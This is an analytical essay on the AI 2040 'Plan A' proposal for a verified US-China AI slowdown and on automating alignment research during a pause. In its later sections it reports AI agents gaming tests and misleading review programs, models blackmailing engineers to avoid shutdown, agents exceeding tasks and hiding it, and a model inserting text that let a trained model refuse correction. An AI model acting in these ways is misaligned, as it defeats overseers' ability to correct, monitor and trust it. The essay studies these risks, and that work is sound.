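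### Checking what the chips are doing

After finding a chip, an inspector still needs to know what it is being used for. The same chips can train new models or run finished ones for customers, and a halt on training has to stop the training while letting customers keep using finished models.

Training a model moves far more data between racks of chips than serving customers does. Racks that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates to its internal numbers, while a rack that serves customers mostly sends text. Plan A would therefore remove the fast network between racks and limit how much data the slower one can carry. At 10 megabytes a second, which may be enough for text, one full update to a model with a trillion internal numbers would take more than a day to send, and training requires many updates. However, researchers have invented training methods that exchange far less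 data, and nobody knows how well these would work with thousands of racks.

As a second check, inspectors would record the data that enters and leaves each rack. A computer they trust would then repeat a random sample of the work to confirm that an approved model had produced the recorded answers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar design, in which operators commit to their records in advance and inspectors test a random sample of them on machines with no outside connection.

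Random sampling lets inspectors check a data centre without repeating most of its computations. If they repeat one in a thousand, a company that hides 1,000 forbidden computations has a 37 percent chance of escaping detection, and one that hides 5,000 has less than a 1 percent chance. As long as each computation is small, 5,000 are far too few to train a leading model. Repeating the sample might take about 1 percent of the data centre's compute. The operator also has to make its computations exactly repeatable, which reduces performance by about 5 percent at the company Thinking Machines.

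The larger drawbacks are the loss of secrecy and privacy, because a machine that can repeat a company's work can also expose its methods and its customers' conversations. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical post, points out that Plan A lets the equivalent of only 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide serve customers without keeping records of what they ask. Another 100 million could run with partial privacy, and 100 billion with none, so about one-millionth of the total would be fully private. If most businesses and political campaigns relied on AI by then, a government could see almost anything they did. Kokotajlo replied that Plan A would still work with much more private compute. He also thinks surveillance would be worse without a deal, with fewer companies and countries controlling the best AI.

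None of this equipment is ready, and Alexander estimates it would take one to two years to develop. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that a treaty to stop training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres restart. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (Friedman) notes that, by the group's own assessment, core parts of the work have not started or are behind schedule. Yet in the scenario, governments go from prototypes to inspecting nearly all the world's AI compute in about three years.

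### What total research transparency publishes

The inspections let each government see what the other is doing. Plan A also lets the public see this, under a rule the group calls total research transparency. *total research transparency would be nice* calls this rule the "beating heart" of the plan. Roughly, anyone can see or try whatever a researcher at a leading company can.

The group's *ai 2040 transparency plan* divides data centres into those that only run approved models for customers and those used for research, where companies must do all their training and experiments. Code, documentation, experimental results and the written reasoning of AI systems are open to anyone who asks. Outsiders can also buy compute in the research centres and run experiments on unfinished models.

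The research centres withhold the models' weights, along with some training data and settings. A covert project that stole the weights would save years of work, and terrorists could remove a stolen model's safeguards. To protect the weights, the centres send out only about a megabyte of data a second, and people bid for a share of that capacity. Any data they obtain also goes into a free public database.

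The group wants this much openness mainly to improve regulation. Officials have to judge which models and methods are too dangerous, and many of the experts with the necessary information now work for the companies that would be regulated. If the evidence were public, academics and rival companies could look for mistakes in a company's safety case. Many more alignment researchers could also work on the latest models.

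Openness would also weaken the incentive to race. Today, a company might gain a lead over its competitors by developing neuralese, which is model reasoning that people cannot read. Under Plan A, competitors would see the discovery almost immediately, so the company would give up a useful way to monitor its models for an advantage it could not keep. This argument is weaker for discoveries that rivals would need months to copy, because a company could still profit from being first.

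Public research would also make it harder for a company or government to train a model with secret loyalties, because others could inspect the training records.

One drawback is that companies might avoid safety tests that could embarrass them, since they could not hide the results. Leading companies would also resist giving their methods to competitors, and American officials would resist giving them to China. Governments could tighten the rules later, but people would still know what they had already read.

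### More chips instead of better methods

Publishing the methods lets covert projects copy them, so Plan A would have most progress come from using more compute and would discourage new methods. Inspectors can count chips and switch them off, but a researcher can memorize a new method and take it elsewhere.

The transparency plan compares total transparency with two more secretive arrangements. Under filtered transparency, researchers work behind a security barrier and the public sees edited reports. Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors must stay inside, and no information about their methods may leave. The group roughly estimates that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47 percent under filtered transparency and 14 percent under algorithmic security.

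Suppose that AI developers achieve a hundredfold gain in effective compute, either entirely through better methods or with 40 times the chips and methods that are 2.5 times as efficient. If methods improve efficiency by a factor *m* and a share *f* of that progress leaks, take the covert project's gain to be *m* to the power *f*:

| Arrangement | Covert gain if all progress comes from methods | Covert gain if most progress comes from chips |
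|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 22 times | 1.8 times |
| Filtered transparency | 9 times | 1.5 times |
| Algorithmic security | 1.9 times | 1.1 times |

In this example, publishing everything while relying on chips helps a covert project about as much as relying on methods under very tight security. The group can therefore be so open, provided regulators can hold back algorithmic progress. To do so, they would have to judge, paper by paper, which discoveries made AI more capable. A company might present a change as making its chatbot more pleasant to use when it also made the model smarter. Davidson's warning about extra chips still applies, since they would make any race after a collapse faster.

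### Who would set the ceiling

The scenario gives an example of how governments would settle a dispute. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress towards AI that keeps learning after its release. This would be very valuable, but it would undermine safety cases that rely on testing a model before release. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and the two leaders threaten each other and bargain until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. In general, countries in the scenario ban a practice when most of them think it is unsafe, with powerful countries counting for more.

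*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is only half of an agreement. The plan explains in detail how governments would monitor one another, and how they could destroy one another's compute if the deal failed (section 8), but it includes no procedure for settling disagreements before that point. Countries usually sign treaties to avoid settling every dispute by a test of strength. The post cites the World Trade Organization, which has formal dispute procedures, as an example. It adds that the gap may be hard to fill, because a procedure that suited Washington would tend to be unacceptable in Beijing.

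Kokotajlo answered that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better system if someone proposed one. He thinks even case-by-case bargaining would be an improvement, because each side would at least know what the other was doing. This is a reasonable defence of the plan as an alternative to a secret race, but a weaker reason to expect good decisions. The governments in the story agree to pause at expert level, which is the most important decision in the plan, but nothing in the bargaining process ensures that they would.

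### Why China might agree, and why the US might not

AI 2040: Plan A expects China to agree mainly because it would be losing the AI race. In the scenario, the US is well ahead in AI and compute in 2029, and its lead is growing. China would also share American fears about social disruption and loss of control. The deal would stop the US from pulling further ahead, show Chinese companies the best American methods and give them years to catch up.

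That argument requires Chinese leaders to see the race as Kokotajlo's team does. The critical post estimates the American lead in AI models at about eight months, and notes that China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and much else. Chinese leaders might expect to catch up, or might doubt that a lead of a few months could decide who dominates the world. Kokotajlo conceded that either belief would significantly weaken his team's case for expecting Chinese support. He added that the US would have more reason to want a deal if it were falling behind.

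Friedman argues that countries facing a common danger must still agree on what each gives up. Access to American research and time to catch up make Plan A attractive to China but would make it hard for Washington to accept. If the deal instead preserved a large American lead, China might see it as a way to keep China behind. Chinese leaders could also understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI that foreigners could inspect.

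*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could expand the scope for cooperation by giving each country more confidence that the other was keeping its commitments. Friedman would reply that inspectors can find out whether a country has broken a rule, but they cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as the balance of power changes. Both points are fair. Verification helps two governments that would accept the terms if they trusted each other, but it cannot help them agree on how to divide the gains.

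Alexander says that the scenario makes the US wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries act in their own interests. Friedman considers this the central flaw, because a scenario meant to test a policy cannot assume the political change that the policy needs. An American president could not carry out Plan A alone. Private companies own the data centres, Congress controls spending, courts would hear challenges, and a formal treaty would need the Senate's consent. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which are all part of the chip supply chain, would want something in return for taking part.

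A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post doubted that a frightened government would choose this policy. Politicians would first have to accept that superintelligence was coming and that controlling it required a deal with China. Even then, the reader thought, they might find it simpler and more popular to take over the AI companies.

The authors would accept part of this criticism, since they individually put the chance of Plan A happening at only 3 to 15 percent. They can reply that a plan may be worth having ready for a crisis even if nobody would adopt it today. But then the scenario tests only what happens after two governments have committed to the plan, and gives no evidence that they would commit.

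Friedman would start with smaller measures, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for particular dangers and limited inspections, along with concessions that either side could reverse. These would be easier to agree on, but he does not show how they would stop an intelligence explosion if one were only a year or two away. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, wants people to write equally detailed scenarios for rival plans, which nobody has done yet.

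### What is left of a deal that starts in 2029

When AI 2040 came out, its calendar roughly matched its authors' forecasts. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they expected advanced AI only slightly sooner than before. A much larger change followed on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Its authors all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. At that point, a company would rather rely on its AI systems alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Even Kokotajlo, who had previously expected this soonest, had given it only a 50 percent chance before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

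The main reason was METR's finding about Anthropic's pace. The group estimates from this finding that AI has already sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its earlier pace. In August, the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than 4 percent.

The evidence is serious but narrow. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup at Anthropic, from all causes, was anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, and several of the group's methods rely heavily on Anthropic's data. They give different dates for the arrival of AI that can replace top researchers:

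- The group's main model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.
- Extending the recent trend in research taste gives the second half of 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do gives late 2027.
- Extending AI researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.

The group published quickly and warned of possible errors. A model that was so wrong about a three-month period could be wrong again, in either direction. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses many sceptics of the new forecasts, but also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better.

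If the forecasts are right, a deal that starts in 2029 has a good chance of coming too late. Even if superintelligence took up to a year to follow expert-level AI, much longer than in the group's own scenario, the chance that it existed before 2029 would be at least 35 to 65 percent, unless developers slowed down first. The true figure would be higher, because expert-level AI might also arrive early in 2028 and lead to superintelligence within months.

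Amodei's proposed wait between models would not close this gap. If AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would otherwise arrive at the end of 2027, the delay Lifland expects would postpone it only to spring 2028.

The inspections, openness and shared ceiling could work in an earlier deal, but governments and companies would have to introduce them in a different order. The group now wants an industry-wide pause as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement. If the inspection equipment takes one to two years to develop, it will be ready between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. A treaty that began in early 2027 would therefore have to rely on cruder methods for one to two years, and could require governments to shut down many data centres. The halt in the scenario lasts only six months. The first stage of an earlier Plan A would look much more like Plan S, the group's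 name for shutting down frontier development first (section 10), and would be more expensive for both governments.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that even before a treaty, companies regularly report how much compute they use for capabilities research, for safety research and for customers, with outside auditors checking the figures. Governments could then limit the share that goes to capabilities research. In an example from Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a company cuts that share from 66 to 20 percent and uses 51 percent of its compute to serve customers. Basic auditing would not be reliable enough to enforce such a limit, but Dean and Larsen think stronger measures could keep the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all the company's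 compute, a company that reported 20 percent could be using 26 percent, which is still less than half of the original 66.

An American pause would use up some of the country's lead before China had promised anything, but the group doubts that continuing would preserve it. It thinks China could probably steal the training recipe, and possibly the weights, if an American company soon trained AI that could replace top researchers.

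A deal in 2029 could still be valuable if developers had reached expert level by then but gone no further. In the scenario, though, governments spend about five years raising the limit on AI capabilities before they have to hold it at expert level. During those years, they could learn from mistakes with weaker systems, and companies in other countries would have time to catch up. In a late deal, governments would have to enforce the pause from the first day, when their inspectors were new and AI systems were already as capable as top human experts.

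## How much alignment research AI can do during a pause

Plan A sets aside about five years at expert level, during which AI systems would do most of the alignment research. For that to be enough, the systems have to do far more work than human researchers would in five years, and people need good reasons to believe the results.

### From copies to researcher-years

A rough estimate of AI research output is the number of copies a developer can run, multiplied by how fast each copy thinks and how much it gets done per hour of thinking, both relative to a human researcher. For example, a hundred thousand copies that think 30 times as fast as a person but get half as much done per hour of thinking would do 1.5 million researcher-years of work in one calendar year.

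Amdahl's law implies that figure is too high if some steps have to wait for people. Suppose a project takes a human researcher ten months. The researcher spends nine of them reading, coding and running experiments, and one deciding what to test and whether to believe the results. If AI systems do the nine months of work in an afternoon, the project still takes a month. The researcher can complete at most ten times as many projects a year, however many AI systems help.

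The same calculation gives a ceiling for a whole pause:

| Share of work that people do at human speed | Largest possible speedup | Most research a five-year pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 10 years' worth |
| 10% | 10 times | 50 years' worth |
| 2% | 50 times | 250 years' worth |
| 1% | 100 times | 500 years' worth |

Once AI systems are fast, reducing the share of the work that people do speeds up research much more than making the AI systems faster. If people do a tenth of the work and AI systems do the rest at 100 times human speed, research goes 9.2 times faster overall. Raising the AI systems to 1,000 times human speed increases that only to 9.9, while halving the human share at the original AI speed increases it to 16.8. Hiring more people would also help if they could divide the judgement among themselves, but there are few experienced alignment researchers to hire.

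### Research with a score to beat

AI systems already do some alignment research well when they can check numerically whether an idea worked. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People will face a version of this problem when they supervise systems smarter than themselves. A method scored 1 if the strong model did as well as it would have after learning from correct answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine agents reached 0.97 after five days and a total of 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. One person working full time would need 20 weeks to work that many hours.

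Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried a wider range of problems. They had AI agents look for ways to train ten failures out of small open models. Researchers can already measure all ten, which include deception, power seeking and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, saw the score and tried again. The agents could not see the test questions or copy a stronger model's behaviour. A method got no credit if it made the model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

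Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents found methods that reduced all ten alignment failures they worked on. The methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 percent.

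The rules favoured the agents. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. The scoring was also strict, and an idea got zero unless it improved results on all of the three to five tests. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's abilities. A researcher with a week to fix a failed first attempt might have done much better. But five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960 in model use, compared with $1,200 for a researcher's eight hours.

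The agents in the experiment tended to have the same ideas, with 98 percent of their methods for the caving-in problem and 95 percent for power seeking using the same basic kind of training. A thousand copies may therefore accomplish far less during a pause than a thousand different researchers. The agents also learned quickly because each training run took half an hour. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each attempt took a week, 150 attempts, five at a time, would take 30 weeks instead of two days. A developer with enough chips could run all 150 at once, but then no attempt could build on an earlier one.

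In a smaller study, one model helped align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training. Helping to align a stronger model is close to what AI systems would need to do during a pause. However, the step from Sonnet 5 to Opus 4.8 is tiny compared with the step from expert-level AI to superintelligence, and the audit covered only failures people had already identified.

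### Choosing what to work on

Someone still had to choose those ten failures and the tests for them. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the blogger frmsaul (2026) expects people to keep this job for a while. AI systems can take over "number-go-up" tasks, whose results anyone can measure. Meanwhile, researchers decide which numbers are worth raising and work out what could go wrong.

AI models are already good at planning experiments when they are given a defined research problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight AI research tasks, using a separate AI coder to run the experiments so that a model's own coding skill would not affect its result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert's score with less than half the computation. This estimate is rough, ranging from slightly more efficient than the expert to more than four times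 as efficient. Even so, the ability to plan experiments that use less computation would be valuable in a pause that rationed chips.

Testing whether a model can pick the right problem is harder, since there is no answer key. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) instead had experienced AI safety researchers score research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise the scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals on which researchers were confident and saw a clear difference in quality. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60 percent of the time, and most models did little better than chance.

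Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, even though they were among the best models at carrying out tasks on their own. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the order of the models means little. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and suspected that the models also had too little time to think.

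The experts' judgements are also an unreliable standard. They agreed only 53 percent of the time before they discussed the proposals and set aside the less confident judgements. A model that disagrees with them could occasionally be right. But if experienced researchers often disagree about which of two safety projects is better, they will also struggle to tell whether a million AI researchers are working on the right ones.

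Studies of other fields have mixed results. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better political science studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found almost the opposite. It gave models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what people published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on the concrete approaches. That test rewards a model for predicting what people did, so a good idea that nobody pursued would count against the model.

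Poor judgement about which projects to pursue would matter less if labour were nearly free, because a developer could try competing proposals instead of choosing between them. This works only if people can tell afterwards which one succeeded.

### What a proof checker can settle

In mathematics, people can verify a proof without trusting its author. A mathematician can write the proof in the language of a program such as Lean, which checks every step. A person then needs to check only that the theorem is stated correctly, however strange the proof is. AI has made remarkable progress under these conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. In November, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted the announcement of a Claude-assisted Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture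 about prime numbers from 1859. AI models have been far less successful at choosing between safety proposals.

Some alignment work could use such checkers. AI systems could prove that the software guarding a data centre never sends out more data than permitted, or prove theorems about how a training method behaves under stated assumptions. But nobody has a formal definition of alignment itself. A proof about a simplified model of training also applies to a real system only if the simplification is accurate, and checking that takes experiment and judgement.

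| Kind of alignment work | How people can check it | How well AI does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about algorithms and security software | A program checks every step | Excellent at mathematical proofs |
| Reducing a failure that has good tests | Run the tests, including some the AI has not seen | Better than researchers' first attempts |
| Choosing problems, and judging whether a method will work on superintelligence | Expert judgement, which often conflicts | Near chance to 60% agreement on *TASTE* |

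If researchers developed the provably safe designs that Alexander and Kokotajlo hope for, a lot of work would move into the top row, although people would still have to decide what the proof should guarantee.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

The middle row depends on fixes working outside the tests. In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from many companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train this behaviour away. Training a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in one test of such scenarios to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from facing the dilemma. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, combined with stories about well-behaved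 AI systems, cut the misbehaviour by more than two-thirds.

Training the model directly on situations like those in the test also raised its score, but did not improve its behaviour in separate audits. An automated researcher that saw only the test score would have had no reason to prefer the advice training, and might have chosen the direct training instead.

Lindsey (2026), who studies the internals of Anthropic's models, was more pessimistic about such training. In December, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it "often generalizes poorly", and reported that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow settings. This is compatible with the earlier success, because training can carry over surprisingly far or hardly at all. Researchers need to know which kind they have before they rely on it.

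Chen and colleagues found that methods developed against three to five different tests carried over to other tests, while methods developed against a single test did not. Researchers can check this on existing models, but nobody can yet test a superintelligence. For that case, which is the most important, they need a theory of why good behaviour persists, or at least a trend that holds over many generations of models.

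### Research from systems that cheat

All this assumes that the AI systems are trying to do what researchers ask, and often they are not. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research group that has long warned about superintelligence, describes agents that exploit the tests meant to check their work, sometimes while acknowledging that they were told not to. Chen and colleagues' monitoring system caught cheating in 39 (2.4 percent) of the 1,601 methods their agents proposed.

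Even a low rate of cheating would be a problem for a large research programme. Suppose a safety argument rests on 100 separate results. If each has a 2.4 percent chance of involving cheating, the chance that none of them does is about 9 percent. If each has a 0.5 percent chance, it is still only 61 percent.

Much of this cheating is currently easy to find. In most of the 39 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others it had disguised training data that imitated the tests, or misled the program reviewing its plans. None of these became a winning method. MIRI cites a finding that in 72 percent of cheating episodes the model wrote out a justification, which a monitor can look for.

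That may not last. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. A misaligned model hiding its intentions could also be dishonest only in work that people have to take on trust, such as the argument that the next model is safe. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' wishes. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and took steps to hide what it had done.

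Sometimes people cannot even tell whether a model was dishonest. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes using Claude Opus 5.5 in an experiment to make a model believe that it accepts correction, even in extreme cases. Without being asked, Claude added a sentence to the training material saying that a model may refuse to carry out a change it finds abhorrent. That sentence reversed the result of the experiment, and the trained model never consented to objectionable retraining. A less curious researcher would have concluded that the technique did not work. When Lundqvist pressed Claude, it said it had probably copied a common phrase, which may be true.

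Honest systems can mislead people as well. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that, even without sabotage, AI systems may produce research that looks convincing but contains serious errors nobody notices. Such errors could lead researchers to believe wrongly that they have a solution, end the pause and build superintelligence, whereas if they simply found no solution, they would know to keep waiting.

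More copies do not necessarily catch these errors, because they share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five tests of a new model each miss a dangerous flaw 20 percent of the time. If the tests fail independently, all five miss the flaw about one time in 3,000. But if they have a 10 percent chance of sharing a blind spot that hides the flaw, all five miss it at least one time in ten. Reviewers from several companies, using different models, would share fewer blind spots, but many models learn from similar data, and human reviewers share biases too.

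People also struggle to keep up with the volume of research. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from researchers at Arcadia Impact, describes three projects in which each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of dense jargon. Researchers who read them often misunderstood what had happened. If AI systems do ten times as much research and people have to check all of it properly, the human share of the work will grow.

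### Carlsmith and Greenblatt on handing over the work

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith thinks the effort to automate this research safely could fail, but he sees many ways to improve the odds. He uses the term "alignment MVP" for AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that developers with such a system can do at least as well as human researchers would have done alone, and much faster. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, it is harder for developers to know when they have one, because a system can produce excellent experiments and still make mistakes its developers cannot see in the open-ended work.

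Carlsmith would use AI for the work it already does well, to make the rest easier to check. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on ways of supervising AI, predicting how its behaviour will carry over to new situations, and detecting hidden plans. For instance, they could plant errors in research papers and measure which review methods found the most. This would replace some guesswork with evidence, though it would not prove that the best method caught every error a clever system might make.

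A simple example illustrates how much this could add. Suppose alignment needs 100 years of research at human speed, of which 60 have a clear score and 40 are open-ended:

| What AI can do | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Scored work 50 times as fast, open-ended work twice as fast | 21 years |
| Scored work 500 times as fast, open-ended work twice as fast | 20 years |
| Same speeds as the first row, but better tests give half of the open-ended work a score | 12 years |
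| Scored work 50 times as fast, open-ended work 10 times as fast | 5 years |

Making AI ten times faster at what it already does well saves one year. Better tests save more than nine years, and better judgement brings the time the work takes close to the length of Plan A's pause.

In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith also considers the case where alignment needs more labour than people can supply and AI cannot safely supply the rest. Developers would then have to severely restrain AI capabilities for as long as it took to find another way, and a five-year pause would not be enough.

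Greenblatt's plans also depend on AI doing much of the work, but most of them leave little time to check it. He puts the risk of takeover low under his ten-year plan, which strongly suggests that he expects automated research to succeed when people have years to build trust in it. In his Plan C, a company has only two to nine months. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at human speed, nine months would produce at most seven and a half years' worth of research, and two months would produce less than two years' worth.

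## How long governments would keep to a slowdown

Under Plan A, governments slow AI for about five years before it reaches expert level, and AI systems then have five years to do alignment research. If the agreement fails early, the world loses those later years, which would be the most productive. The plan's designers think there is about an even chance that it will fail within a decade.

### Two forecasts of deal decline

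A slowdown can collapse, or it can decay until it no longer works. The AI 2040 team calls both outcomes "deal decline". Lifland puts the chance of decline within five years at roughly 35 to 40 percent, split about equally between collapse and decay, but stresses that this is very uncertain. Friedman cites the team's estimate of about 48 percent within ten years.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a deal could break down in several ways. A new American president might be much keener on AI than the one who signed. A war over Taiwan might end the inspections, even if it had nothing to do with AI. Or the two governments might fail to settle one of their many arguments about which AI systems were safe. Once the inspections stopped, each country would fear that the other was racing and would probably start racing too.

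The midpoint of Lifland's range is a 62.5 percent chance that the deal lasts five years. That implies about a 9 percent chance each year that it ends (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625). For the deal to have a 52 percent chance of lasting ten years, that yearly risk would have to fall to about 4 percent after the fifth year.

One possible reason for the fall is that fragile deals fail first. If half of all possible deals were fragile, with a 23 percent chance of failing each year, and half were sturdy, with a 0.3 percent chance, the mix would match both forecasts. A deal that had survived for five years would then have a 79 percent chance of being sturdy, so governments could plan a long pause with much more confidence then than when they signed.

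The team has also run about ten role-playing exercises in which the United States and China had already agreed in principle to something like Plan A. In roughly two of them, players limited compute without finding out what companies used it for. They kept tightening the limit, and alignment research made little progress. After a couple of years, a new administration lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AI took over. Two games are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that a new government can more easily abandon a slowdown that has produced few results.

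The designers expect a complete shutdown of frontier development to be no more durable. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) quotes them as writing that even a well-run shutdown "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". All these forecasts come from one small team, so they are not independent.

### From seven years to a few months

With these yearly risks, a ten-year deal would work for about seven years on average, made up of about four of the first five years and just under three of the next five. The pause at expert level would therefore last less than three years on average, instead of five. If a decayed agreement still worked half as well as a healthy one, the ten-year average would rise to about seven and a half years.

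All of this assumes that governments sign, and estimates of that chance differ. In a supplement to AI 2040, Hamamoto found separate estimates by five of the plan's authors, ranging from 3 to 15 percent. These were for Plan A as the supplement defines it, a verified international slowdown with total research transparency. The summary by 80,000 Hours gives 5 to 20 percent for "Plan A (or something like it)". The looser description probably explains much of the difference.

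Multiplying each range by the average life of a deal gives the time the world can expect from one today:

| Chance of a deal | Expected time at the low end | Expected time at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| 3–15%, Plan A as defined | 2.5 months | 12 months |
| 5–20%, Plan A or something like it | 4 months | 16 months |

Another of Lifland's estimates leads to a similar result. If governments attempt Plan A, he expects about six years between AI that can fully automate coding and AI capable of taking over, compared with about one year in a race. Multiplying the five extra years by a 3 to 15 percent chance gives between two and nine months.

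A president deciding whether to sign a deal should use the seven-year estimate, because the low odds of signing are irrelevant to someone who can sign. An alignment researcher planning their work should use the estimate of a few months, because they have to allow for the likelihood that no deal will happen. A campaigner needs to know how much their work changes the odds. Raising the chance of a deal by one percentage point adds about 25 days to the expected length of the slowdown.

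The same distinction applies to the risk of takeover. Lifland's median estimate of the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI is 72 percent if governments attempt Plan A and 25 percent if companies race. Signing would therefore raise that chance by 47 percentage points, while a 3 to 15 percent chance of signing would raise it by 1.4 to 7 points.

An average of a few months can also be misleading, because it combines a large chance of gaining no time with a small chance of gaining many years. A 7 percent chance of gaining seven years averages out to about six months. In section 2's model with eight alignment problems to solve, this small chance of a long slowdown raises the probability of success by about 5 percentage points, while a guaranteed six months raises it by less than 1. With one problem, the guaranteed six months is better, adding 8 points instead of 3. People who think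 alignment is many separate problems should therefore care more about an unlikely treaty than they would if they looked only at the average time gained.

The odds that governments will adopt a slowdown can change quickly. Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate when he spoke to Lawfare in early August, less than a month after AI 2040 came out. He called the AI employees' open letter "really encouraging". Since then, however, his team has moved its forecasts for advanced AI earlier, slightly in August and sharply in November, which would leave governments less time to negotiate.

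### What arms control suggests

*Introducing Plan A* treats arms control as the clearest precedent. Its examples are START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. A longer list includes some sturdier agreements:

| Agreement | In operation | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | Still in force, although North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
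| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | The US withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | The US withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START | 1994–2009 | Expired on schedule |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired three years later |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 | The US withdrew |

These agreements operated for a combined total of about 147 years, counting New START only until its suspension, and four of them broke down. That is a 2.7 percent risk of breakdown per year, or about 24 percent over ten years, half of what AI 2040 forecasts. Excluding the Non-Proliferation Treaty raises the ten-year risk to 36 percent. The sample is tiny and omits agreements that never took effect.

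Those omissions matter because governments often sign agreements and then fail to ratify them. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University in Sweden found that 33 states had signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it. The Iran deal's negotiators avoided this problem by making it a political agreement that did not need the US Senate's approval, but this also made it easy for the next president to leave.

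The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German arms-control experts, considers legally binding treaties the most stable form of arms control because they are comparatively hard to leave. An emergency deal on AI would probably be a non-treaty agreement, like the Iran nuclear deal, because a frightened president would not want to wait for two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. The president could act first and seek ratification later, but the deal would be easiest to abandon in its early years.

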